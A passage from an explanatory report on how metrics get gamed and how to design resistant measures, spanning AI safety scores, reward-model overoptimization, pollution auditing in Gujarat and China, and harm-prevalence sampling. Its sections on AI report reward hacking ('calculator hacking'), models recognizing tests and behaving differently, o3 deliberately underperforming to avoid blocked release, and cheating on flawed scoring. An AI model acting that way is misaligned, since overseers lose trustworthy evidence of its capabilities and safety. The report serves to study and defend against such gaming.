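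The problem did not end with GPT-5.1. In GPT-5.4, calculator hacking still occurred in about 35 of every 100,000 answers.

### How far a company can push a learned score

Reward models are another source of trouble, alongside user ratings and training bugs. Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, so that its scores predict which answers people will prefer. The reward model makes mistakes, and they matter more the harder a company trains an assistant to score well on it.

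Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models to imitate the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then selected answers that scored well on a smaller model, or trained a model to produce them, and checked how the gold model scored those answers.

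The small model's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell.

One way to push a score is "best-of-*n*" sampling, in which the assistant writes *n* answers and the reward model picks its favorite. For this method, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score *R* follows a simple curve:

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

*d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the assistant would normally write. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and it grows slowly as *n* rises. The number α describes how fast the gold score improves at first, and β describes how quickly the reward model's mistakes reduce that improvement as *d* grows. The score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at *d* = α/β.

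With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.3, the curve looks like this:

| Answers to choose from (*n*) | Distance (*d*) | Gold score (*R*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

Choosing from 10 answers gives most of the benefit, and choosing from 60,000 loses most of it. A company that watched only the small model's score would see steady improvement down the table.

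Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after trying values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall that followed a slightly different formula.

The fall in the gold score is more worrying than ordinary selection error. In Manheim's basketball example, choosing taller players still helps on average. Gao and colleagues show that if a reward model's mistakes were simple random noise of that kind, the gold score would grow more slowly than expected but would never drop. It did drop, so the mistakes must have had some other pattern. The search may have reached unusual answers that the small model greatly overrated.

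Larger reward models and more comparisons both delayed the fall. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than guessing. But because the gold score also came from a model, the experiment can't show when people would start to find the answers worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe limit depends on the amount of data. Their rule is roughly:

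best possible improvement ∝ √min(log *M*, *K*)

*M* is the number of comparisons behind the reward model, and *K* is the KL divergence that the company allows, which is *d*² in the earlier formula. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If *K* is below log *M*, the company could safely train the assistant further. If *K* is above log *M*, the reward model can't reliably guide the extra training, which starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

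More data brings diminishing returns because logarithms grow slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, so the company can push about twice as far. But the best possible improvement rises by only about 41%, because it grows with the square root of log *M*.

Aouad and colleagues proved their limit for a simplified case in which the quality of each answer is independent of the others. They then tested the rule with up to 300,000 comparisons from a gold model much larger than the one used in 2022, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The gold score still came from a model, so a company using the rule would need to check it against real users.

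### Models that recognize tests

A model can also distort a safety score by behaving differently during the test. Most current models can tell tests from real use when asked. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 real conversations and standard tests and asked it to sort them. It correctly labeled at least 98.9% of every kind of test and mistook only 5.4% of the real conversations for tests. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py.

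Models are much less likely to raise the possibility that they are being tested unprompted. In 27% of tests for scheming and 0.018% of real conversations, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, which checks for behavior its developers did not intend.

The rate at which models recognize tests seems to be rising. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that a pre-release Claude model considered in nearly every case that it might be in an alignment test. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no test recognition to nearly the American level within a few months. The institute also warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

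Developers may be unintentionally training models to consider whether they are being tested. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied o3 while the company was training it to solve harder problems, before its safety training began. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. The researchers suggest that thinking about how a task is graded helps a model earn rewards in many situations, so training keeps reinforcing such thinking.

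In one experiment, the model learned that a high score on a set of questions would stop its developers from releasing it. The finished version of o3 misbehaved in 10.8% of these tests, which were designed to catch a model deliberately giving wrong answers, up from 1.7% before safety training. A developer who trusted those scores would have underestimated what the model could do.

### Does recognizing a test change the result?

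Recognizing a test matters for a safety score only if the model then acts differently, and the experiments disagree about how often it does.

An assistant may behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment from Claude Sonnet 4.5's system card. Researchers suppressed the model's internal patterns linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This suggests that recognizing tests had improved its behavior, although the suppression could also have had other effects.

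*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a simpler experiment, which added one sentence to a task that tempts models to cheat. The sentence told the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

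*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions during long tasks, both in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for raised its score substantially if the description was right and lowered it substantially if the description was wrong.

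These results are compatible if a model's behavior depends more on what it guesses the test rewards than on being tested. The sentence peralice added mentioned behavior, which may have revealed the test's purpose. A model that correctly guesses it is in an honesty test may become more honest, while one that mistakes the same test for a coding contest may cut corners to finish. A safety score could therefore be too high or too low.

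Developers could report more about how recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports an internal sign of test recognition, linked to a specific choice by the model, in 43% of audit transcripts. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. But the card gives little or no estimate of how recognition changed those choices, so a reader can't tell whether to adjust the model's safety scores up or down.

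### What this means for published safety scores

The AI Security Institute's finding does not show that the Claude model was hiding bad behavior, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and still act as it would have otherwise.

A good safety score is weaker evidence when the model may have recognized that it was being tested. Suppose a model completes 1,000 safety tests without a failure, and in 950 of them its reasoning mentions that it might be in a test. If suspecting a test doesn't change the model's behavior, all 1,000 results count, and the true failure rate is very probably below 0.3%. If it might change the model's behavior, only the other 50 results show how the model acts when it doesn't suspect a test, and no failures in 50 tests is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%. Even those 50 may not be reliable, because a model can recognize a test without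 mentioning it in its reasoning.

Safety training can add to that uncertainty. In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests, which tempts a model to falsify records, o3 reasoned about grading or oversight in 54.9% of cases before the later stages of training and 2.7% after them. Its rate of misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. They could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about grading and oversight.

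The same doubt applies to reports that models cheat less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. In peralice's wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 also cheated only about a third as often as the next-best model. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming task that had a flawed scoring system and wasn't built as a trap.

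An assistant is much less likely to distort numbers from live use, such as a deflection or recontact rate, because there is no test for it to recognize. Even in live use, OpenAI found reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring of live use, and audits that try to provoke bad behavior.

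### How this differs from gaming by people

The GPT-4o update reached ChatGPT's users within two days. The English ambulance trusts that altered response times developed the habit over years, and about two-thirds of trusts showed no sign of it, which gave inspectors something to compare the others with. When a company updates its assistant, any fault reaches every copy at once, so the best comparison is usually the previous version. But repairs are also faster. OpenAI restored the old model in about a day, while Wiltshire's ambulance service was still altering times long after inspectors had caught it.

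Staff exposed several of the worst cases in the English health service, including patients losing their eyesight in Bristol. A company can't expect its assistant to report a faulty reward in the same way. The company can sometimes spot one by reading the model's reasoning, as long as the model keeps writing it down. Otherwise it depends on users and its own staff to notice the fault, and OpenAI overruled the staff who had doubts about GPT-4o.

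The biggest advantage is that a company can run a model again. A researcher can repeat a task hundreds of times and change one sentence, as peralice did, or give two versions of the model the same conversations and compare their answers. Nobody could replay a month at Bristol Eye Hospital without the target to see how many follow-up appointments the hospital would have kept.

The accuracy of a rerun depends on how closely it reproduces real conditions. When Williams and colleagues used stored conversations to estimate how often GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real figure was 21 times higher. They think this was mainly because their test setup did not match the live product closely enough.

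## Which measurement designs have resisted gaming?

The designs with the strongest evidence take record-keeping away from the people being evaluated. In Gujarat, India, new rules for pollution auditors cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In China, reported air pollution rose by about 35% when monitoring stations began sending their readings straight to the central government. But accurate records can't fix a target that leaves out important work, and the remedies for that problem rest more on theory than on trials.

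### Strong rewards for half of a job

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain how a target can do harm even when nobody falsifies anything. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores in basic skills. The bonus leads the teacher to spend more time on those skills and less on work the test doesn't cover, such as encouraging curiosity.

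The model also applies to an employee at the gas supplier who splits their time between billing questions, which the supplier counts, and urgent cases, which it doesn't.

- The employee puts effort *t*₁ into billing questions and *t*₂ into urgent cases, at a personal cost of *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂).
- The supplier gains *B*(*t*₁, *t*₂) but sees only *x* = *t*₁ + ε, where ε is a random measurement error with variance σ².
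- The employee's pay is *w* = α*x* + β, where α is a bonus for each unit of measured work and β is a fixed salary.

The employee adds measured work until the next unit costs as much effort as the bonus is worth. Given that response, the bonus that leaves the two sides best off together is:

α = (*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) ÷ (1 + *r*σ²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂))

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of one more unit of each kind of work. *C*₁₁, *C*₁₂ and *C*₂₂ are the second derivatives of the cost, and the ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is how much urgent work the employee drops for each extra unit of billing work. The second half of the formula shrinks the bonus when the measure is noisy, because an employee who dislikes risk (*r*) wants extra pay when income depends on luck.

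Suppose an extra hour on billing questions is worth $20 to the supplier, an extra hour on urgent cases is worth $30, and each hour the employee adds to billing takes half an hour from urgent cases. With no measurement error, the best bonus is 20 − 30 × 0.5, or $5 an hour. The table assumes that each dollar of bonus adds 0.1 hours of billing work.

| Bonus per hour | Hours added to billing | Hours lost from urgent cases | Gain to the supplier | Cost of the employee's extra effort | Net gain |
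|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | $2.50 | $1.25 | $1.25 |
| $10 | 1 | 0.5 | $5 | $5 | $0 |
| $20 | 2 | 1 | $10 | $20 | −$10 |

A $20 bonus would be ideal if billing were the whole job, but here it leaves the supplier and the employee $10 worse off together than no bonus would. If an hour on urgent cases were worth $40, the best bonus would be zero, even though the supplier measures billing work perfectly. If doing one task instead makes the other easier, *C*₁₂ is negative and the best bonus goes up.

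Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a more extreme case, in which a contractor remodels a home. The owner can easily check whether the work finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without those qualities, and the contractor can move effort freely between them and speed, the best contract has no bonus for speed, because any bonus would lead the contractor to put all their effort into speed.

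These results assume that people do some of the unmeasured work without a reward for it. That is plausible for salaried support staff, many of whom would help a customer who smelled gas regardless of their bonus. It is less plausible for a vendor whose only income is a fee per resolution.

They also suggest dividing the tasks between people, with strong rewards for those whose work is easy to measure and weak ones for the rest. The supplier could give its billing team a bonus and pay a separate emergency team a flat salary. But the billing team would still decide which customers to pass on, so it could raise its own figures by not passing on customers who needed the emergency team.

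### Trusting a manipulable number less

Rewards can also make a number less informative. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies someone who uses a reported number to estimate a quality they can't see, knowing that people will inflate the number if it matters to them.

Suppose the gas supplier uses several outside support vendors and wants to estimate how well each one solves problems. For each vendor, the supplier sees *x* = η + *m*βγ, where η is the vendor's true performance, β is now the weight the supplier puts on the reported number, γ is the vendor's skill at gaming, and *m* is how easy the number is to manipulate. The supplier's estimate is β*x* plus a constant. A higher weight leads every vendor to inflate its number more, but those most skilled at gaming inflate theirs the most, so a high score could come from either good service or gaming.

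Frankel and Kartik give illustrative weights. Before anyone games the number, the data justify a weight of 1. If the supplier then re-estimates the weight each time vendors adapt, it might settle at 0.7. But the best choice is lower still, perhaps 0.6. If gaming skill is unrelated to true performance, their formulas imply roughly these errors:

| Weight on the reported number | Average squared error (ignoring the number = 100) |
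|---|---|
| 1 | 87 |
| 0.7 | 30 |
| 0.6 | 27 |

Most of the improvement comes from noticing that vendors have adapted. The last step adds a little more but is hard to sustain. At a weight of 0.6, vendors inflate their numbers less, which makes the numbers more reliable, so a new analysis would justify raising the weight to about 0.75. If a manager did that, vendors would inflate them more.

Frankel and Kartik describe their model as deliberately stylized, and it treats everything people do to raise the number as worthless. If a heavier weight also encourages vendors to solve more problems, the supplier loses some of that effort when it cuts the weight. In some settings, gaming also loses no information, because better performers always find it easier to raise their scores, so the ranking stays correct even though every score is inflated.

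### New rules for auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, industrial plants in Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid their own auditors. The rules were strict: the regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports, and an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. But plants often paid less for an audit than it cost to take the measurements, which suggests that some auditors weren't taking them.

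Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants and changed the rules for those plants for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900. Plants under the old rules reported paying 24,000 on average.
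- Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, without warning, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors' reported readings clustered just below the legal limit. For airborne particles, for example, auditors put 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but when the colleges checked, only 19% were in that range. Auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit, while the colleges found 59%.

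Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement came from the rules and not from a better choice of firm. Misreporting continued, however, with auditors still putting 39% of the particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

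The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or by between 0.11 and 0.14 if the few most extreme readings count for less. Most of the fall was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. Better reports might not have reduced pollution if nobody had acted on them.

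Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. With rechecks alone, for example, an auditor would still have a reason to please the plant that hires it. Rechecks are probably the easiest change for an AI company to copy, but it shouldn't expect an 80% improvement from them alone.

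An AI company that hires and pays its own safety testers, and can drop them, has much the same arrangement as the old system in Gujarat. The closest equivalent to the new system would be a fund that several AI companies pay into and that assigns testers at random.

### Automatic monitors in China

Chinese city officials used to collect air-pollution readings themselves and send them to the central government, which did not validate them. Pollution targets could affect the officials' promotions, and the officials could leave out the dirtiest hours or report a lower number.

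In 2012 the government began connecting the stations to a network that sent readings to the capital and the public in real time. The system raised an alert if readings from nearby stations didn't match. It also made selective reporting harder by raising the minimum number of days of readings a station needed to calculate a yearly average from 60 to 324.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings from just before and just after 654 stations in 123 cities switched over. Reported levels of PM10, a standard measure of small airborne particles, jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, about 35% of the average after the switch. The instruments that measured PM10 had not changed, and satellite readings of haze showed no jump. Evidently, the air was as dirty as before and the earlier reports had understated the pollution.

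The higher readings after automation persisted for at least the following year and did not bunch at the official cut-offs. The American Economic Association's research summary, *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022), describes the earlier manipulation as widespread. The estimated jump in readings was positive in more than 70% of the cities where the researchers could measure it separately, and statistically clear in 33 of 74. Officials had mostly altered the readings for PM10, which determined the official pollution index more than 90% of the time. Readings for sulphur dioxide, which rarely affected the index, showed no clear jump.

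Automated monitoring can still be gamed. Greenstone and colleagues mention press reports of people spraying water in front of a monitor, and a real-time link would transmit the artificially low reading. Gaming can also shift to other measures. *E vs G Environmental Policy and Earnings Manipulation in China*, a conference paper, links the automated network to companies manipulating their reported earnings.

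Companies that run assistants already record every conversation automatically. To get the benefit that China did, they would have to send those records to someone outside the product team before the team could edit or select them. Even then, the dashboard could still count a customer who gave up as a resolution, although the logs recorded what happened accurately. US Social Security had the same problem with its published waiting times, which were accurate by its own definition but far shorter than the real waits.

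Heckman and colleagues separate accounting manipulation, which changes only the records, from responses that change the service itself. Audits and automatic records work mainly against accounting manipulation. They would have caught the ambulance trusts that rewrote their response times, but not the Bristol eye hospital that kept accurate records and met its target by delaying follow-up appointments.

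### Checks that people can't predict

After reviewing the English health targets, Bevan and Hood proposed making measurement less predictable, auditing the data, and sending inspectors on random visits. They thought these remedies would reduce gaming but not end it, and they did not test them.

One argument for unpredictable measurement is that fully describing a target and how it is measured almost invites people to game it. The proposed alternative is measures that are "transparent in process and in retrospect but not in real time". With speed cameras, for example, drivers may know where the cameras are but not which ones are on or exactly what speed triggers them.

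People who know a threshold can avoid detection by staying below it. Harold Shipman, a family doctor, murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistical check on deaths, applied to the old records, would have identified him in 1988. But Shipman seemed able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion, so Bevan and Hood doubt that the check would have caught him if he had known about it. The gas supplier would have a milder version of this problem if it announced that it audits any team with a deflection rate above 90%, because its teams would stop at 89%.

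Gujarat provides some evidence for this remedy. Auditors knew that colleges would recheck 20% of readings, but not which ones. If an auditor invented ten readings and each had an independent 20% chance of being rechecked, the chance of at least one recheck would be 89%. Rechecking a fifth of the readings therefore provides most of the deterrence of rechecking them all, as long as someone punishes auditors who are caught.

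Bevan and Hood wanted a permanent body to audit the data, like the "Office of Performance Data" that Robert Behn had proposed. English hospitals already had many inspectors, but checks on the data were occasional and scattered, so another inspector who relied on the same data would not have helped.

Random visits can reveal things that nobody recorded. Bevan and Hood cite Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, which found that inspectors rarely left without a useful tip from staff. At an AI company, the equivalent would be to talk privately with the people who review flagged conversations or test new models. Some of OpenAI's testers felt that the flattering GPT-4o update was slightly off while its metrics still looked good.

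### Averages and longer windows

An average removes the reward for just getting past a cut-off, and it also captures improvements that a pass rate misses. In Gujarat, pollution fell clearly, but the share of readings that met the legal standard rose by less than three percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants had become cleaner without getting under the limit. A regulator who tracked only the pass rate would have concluded that the reform had failed.

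England's ambulance services and secondary schools switched from cut-offs to averages, and 14 hospital trusts tested an average in their emergency departments for four years, with mixed results. An average suits measures such as the time from a flag to a decision, where every hour matters. But an average can hide a few disastrous delays among many quick decisions, so a company should also publish the time that the slowest tenth of cases exceed.

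A longer window makes it harder to look good on one chosen day. In the US job-training program, it also gave staff a reason to support people for three months, after which the support stopped. Counting customers who return within 30 days instead of seven would expose more temporary fixes by the gas supplier's assistant, but it would also count more people who return with unrelated problems, and the results would take longer to arrive. If the supplier updates its assistant every week, about four versions will have been live during a 30-day window, and it may be hard to tell which one caused a rise in returns.

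### Pairing a number with what it might displace

A paired measure addresses Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem. In the earlier example, the best bonus for billing was $5 because the supplier couldn't measure urgent cases. If it could measure both without error, it could pay the full $20 for billing and $30 for urgent cases, and the employee would have no reason to neglect either. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that factories that pay by the piece often monitor quality carefully too.

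The second measure has to cover the work that people would otherwise drop. In the supplier's invented month, 40 of the 60 urgent customers (67%) reached staff. If the assistant had blocked all 60, the deflection rate would have barely changed, but the share of urgent customers reaching staff would have fallen to zero.

But the team could also relabel as routine the 20 urgent customers who failed to get through, as staff at many English ambulance trusts allegedly did with late calls. All 40 customers still labelled urgent would then have reached staff. Someone outside the team should therefore decide which customers were urgent, preferably without knowing who got through.

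Pairs of metrics can also fail if both miss the same problem. Deflection and resolution can both count a silent customer as a success, so reporting both gives little protection against that mistake. Klarna's satisfaction scores and repeat inquiries both looked good in its assistant's first month, but its chief executive later said that quality had suffered.

### Asking people outside the organization's control

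An independent survey can show whether official figures match people's experience. In England, for example, patients reported longer emergency waits than their hospitals did. Independent measurements can also create pressure for reform. In 2008 the US Embassy in Beijing began posting hourly readings of fine particles on Twitter, and these were typically higher than the official Chinese figures. Greenstone and colleagues describe the public doubts that followed as part of the background to China's automation of its air monitoring.

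An outside survey is independent only if the outsider also chooses whom to ask. A company that supplies the contact list can leave out customers who gave up before getting an answer. US Social Security's phone survey missed everyone who dealt only with the automated system, a gap that matters even if nobody manipulates the answers. Surveys also suit some harms better than others. A researcher can safely ask a customer about a gas bill, but contacting someone because they told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts could frighten them and breach their privacy.

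### What the designs would mean for an assistant

The experiments in Gujarat and China did not involve AI, so most of the uses below are inferences. Entries marked "in use" describe what an AI company or outside tester already does. Those uses show that a design is practical, and sometimes that it can expose a fault, but they don't test whether it reduces gaming.

| Design | Deflection | Refusal | Escalation |
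|---|---|---|---|
| Less weight on the number | Make it a small part of the team's bonus | Don't choose a model on its refusal score alone | Don't pay reviewers per case |
| Independent rechecks | Outsiders reread a sample of "resolved" chats | Outsiders run their own tests (in use) | Outsiders reread a sample of dismissed flags |
| Automatic records | Send logs to an auditor before the team can edit them | Log which filter blocked each request | Record the time of every flag and decision |
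| Unpredictable checks | Testers pose as customers on random days | Draw prompts from a private pool | Stage worrying conversations without warning reviewers |
| Averages | Average time to reach a person | Average severity of harmful answers | Average time from flag to decision |
| Longer windows | Count people who return within 30 days | Judge whole conversations | Follow up on reports months later |
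| Paired measures | Add the share of urgent customers who reach staff | Report harmful answers with over-refusals (in use) | Report false alarms with missed cases |
| Outside surveys | Ask customers if the problem is solved | Ask users what a refusal stopped them doing | Ask parents who volunteer whether test alerts arrived |

Each design also gives people something new to game, and some cost much more than others.

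| Design | How people could game it | Main cost | Evidence from other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less weight on the number | Lobby to raise the weight again | Weaker incentive for real improvement | Theory |
| Independent rechecks | Influence the choice of checker | Higher fees and repeated work | Randomized experiment, with other changes |
| Automatic records | Change the conversation instead of the log | Secure systems and privacy safeguards | Comparison before and after automation |
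| Unpredictable checks | Leak the timing or recognize the tester | Staff time, and less comparable results | Part of the Gujarat experiment |
| Averages | Speed up easy cases and neglect hard ones | Rare disasters are harder to see | Mixed results in England |
| Longer windows | Help people only until the window closes | Slower feedback | Small survey in job training |
| Paired measures | Relabel cases, or neglect a third kind of work | Someone has to judge more conversations | Theory, and common practice in factories |
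| Outside surveys | Choose who gets the survey | Low response rates | Exposed a gap in emergency waits |

Testing an AI model with a private pool of prompts has a weakness, because the model may recognize that a prompt is a test even if it has never seen it before. Secrecy that works on hospital managers may therefore not work on an assistant. Rechecking real conversations avoids this problem.

A company with little money could start by rechecking a random sample and adding a second measure for urgent cases. One outside reviewer could do both using the same conversations. China's network was expected to cost more than two billion yuan, mostly for new equipment, but an assistant's logs already exist.

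### Can the public hold anyone to account for a hidden measure?

Secret or changing measures make it harder for outsiders to compare one year with the next. They also give an organization an excuse to drop a number that has become embarrassing. Social Security removed its live waiting times while callers were still on hold for about an hour. Intercom announced its new resolution rate, but the change could raise a company's figure without helping any more customers.

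Bevan and Hood answer that an organization can use randomness and still be open about its process, just as everyone can know the rules of a lottery without knowing which numbers will come up. It can publish its procedure in advance and its documents afterwards, so the public loses only the ability to see the details in real time. They add that surprise matters less when inspectors judge people against broad standards, which are harder to game by preparing for a particular date.

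This is a good defense of random checks but a weaker one of changing definitions, because an organization that picks its measure after seeing the results can choose one that improved. The gas supplier could avoid this by publishing one headline figure every quarter under a fixed definition, along with a list of ten other measures. An outsider would draw three of the ten at random to decide the team's bonus and reveal them when the quarter ended. The supplier would then publish the results for all ten. Hospitals would struggle to do this because they would have to collect ten sets of data, but the supplier could calculate many of the measures from logs it already keeps.

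People also deserve to know how they could lose their bonus or contract, and a vendor can't price work if the buyer might redefine success later. Gujarat's auditors didn't have this problem because they knew their fee, the chance of a recheck and how the accuracy bonus worked. The only thing they couldn't know was which plants the colleges would visit.

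## How can a company tell whether a safety metric still tracks harm?

A company has to measure the harm separately, in a random sample of its users' conversations, and check whether the metric still matches the result. A few hundred conversations are enough for common problems, but rare harms need tens of thousands, so companies use AI models to grade the conversations and then have to correct for the models' mistakes.

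### Counting harm in a random sample

If reviewers read *n* randomly chosen conversations and find *k* harmful ones, the estimated prevalence *p* is *k*/*n*. The margin of error is about 2 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If the gas supplier's reviewers find a wrong answer in 40 of 400 conversations, the estimated prevalence is 10%, give or take three percentage points.

A company has to sample from all conversations, because reading only those a filter flagged won't show what the filter missed. Companies often leave some out. The ChatGPT samples that Williams and colleagues used exclude temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and anyone who has not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Someone in a crisis might well choose a temporary chat, so estimates from these samples could miss some of the people at greatest risk.

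Small samples often contain no cases of a rare harm. In the supplier's invented month, 20 of the 10,000 conversations involved an urgent customer who never reached staff. A random sample of 500 has a 37% chance of including none of them, which might lead a manager to conclude that the problem did not exist.

Finding no cases in a sample puts an upper limit on the likely true rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* conversations contain no cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a company that finds no cases in *n* conversations can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. For 500 conversations, the limit is 0.6%, or 60 customers a month, which is three times the real number. The supplier would need to read 3,000 conversations and find no cases to lower the limit to 0.1%.

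Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily where harm is likely and then correcting for it. Suppose software marks 500 of the supplier's 10,000 conversations because they mention a smell of gas, medical equipment or disconnection. Reviewers read 250 of those 500 and 250 of the other 9,500. Each harmful case counts as two in the marked group and as 38 in the unmarked group. If 15 of the 20 urgent customers are in the marked group, reviewers should find seven or eight of them, compared with about one in an ordinary sample of 500. But they have only about a 12% chance of finding any of the other five, and each one they find adds 38 to the estimate. The method works best when the software misses very few cases.

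### When the grader makes mistakes

A grader's sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that it flags. Its specificity is the share of harmless ones that it leaves alone. The share of all conversations that it flags, *q*, combines correct flags and false alarms:

*q* = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true prevalence gives:

*p* = (*q* + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

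Suppose that 100 of 100,000 conversations are harmful, and that a grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 100 | 190 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 99,800 | 99,810 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful conversations, wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, and flags 0.19% of all conversations. Correcting for its errors gives a true rate of harm of (0.0019 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.0009 ÷ 0.899, or 0.1%. The uncorrected rate is almost twice that, because slightly more than half of the flagged conversations are harmless.

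The correction is very sensitive to the grader's specificity. If the company assumed a specificity of 99.95%, it would estimate a prevalence of 0.16%. At 99.85% the estimate would be 0.04%, and at 99.8% it would be negative. People would have to check about 100,000 harmless conversations to measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value.

Having people read the 190 flagged conversations takes much less work. They would confirm 90 as harmful, and dividing 90 by the sensitivity of 90% gives 100 harmful conversations, so the company doesn't need the specificity. It still needs the sensitivity, which is hard to measure in live use because the ten missed cases are somewhere among 99,810 unflagged conversations. The company could test the grader on harmful conversations that people have already identified, although people may also have missed the subtlest ones.

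False alarms also make changes in harm look smaller. If the number of harmful conversations fell from 100 to 50, the grader would flag about 145 instead of 190, so the company's chart would show a drop of only 24% rather than 50%.

### Replaying public conversations

Sampling live conversations finds harm only after it has reached users. To estimate harm before release, OpenAI's researchers replay old conversations with a new model. They keep a conversation up to one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next answer. A grader then counts the failures.

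Outsiders usually can't do this, because real conversations are private. Sheahan and Carroll tested whether they could use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Its users got free access to two older OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024 and agreed to have their chats released without identifying details.

Sheahan and Carroll drew about 100,000 of these conversations at random. Five OpenAI models, o3 and four from the GPT-5 series, each wrote a new final answer for every conversation. Another copy of GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers for 19 kinds of failure, including unsafe advice about self-harm, hateful content and lying about tools. The researchers compared the failure rates with those in live ChatGPT use, which they estimated from at least about 200,000 conversations per model. With 100,000 replayed conversations, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 0.003%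 on the rate of any failure that never appeared.

For the three newest models, the estimates were wrong by a factor of about three on average, so an estimate of 10 failures per 100,000 answers would typically mean a live rate between 3 and 30. Across all five models, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11. Because the rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, the estimates are accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but they are far too rough to show whether a new version has cut a particular failure by a third.

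The results were more encouraging for comparing models. For each kind of failure, Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models by WildChat rate and by live rate. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship.

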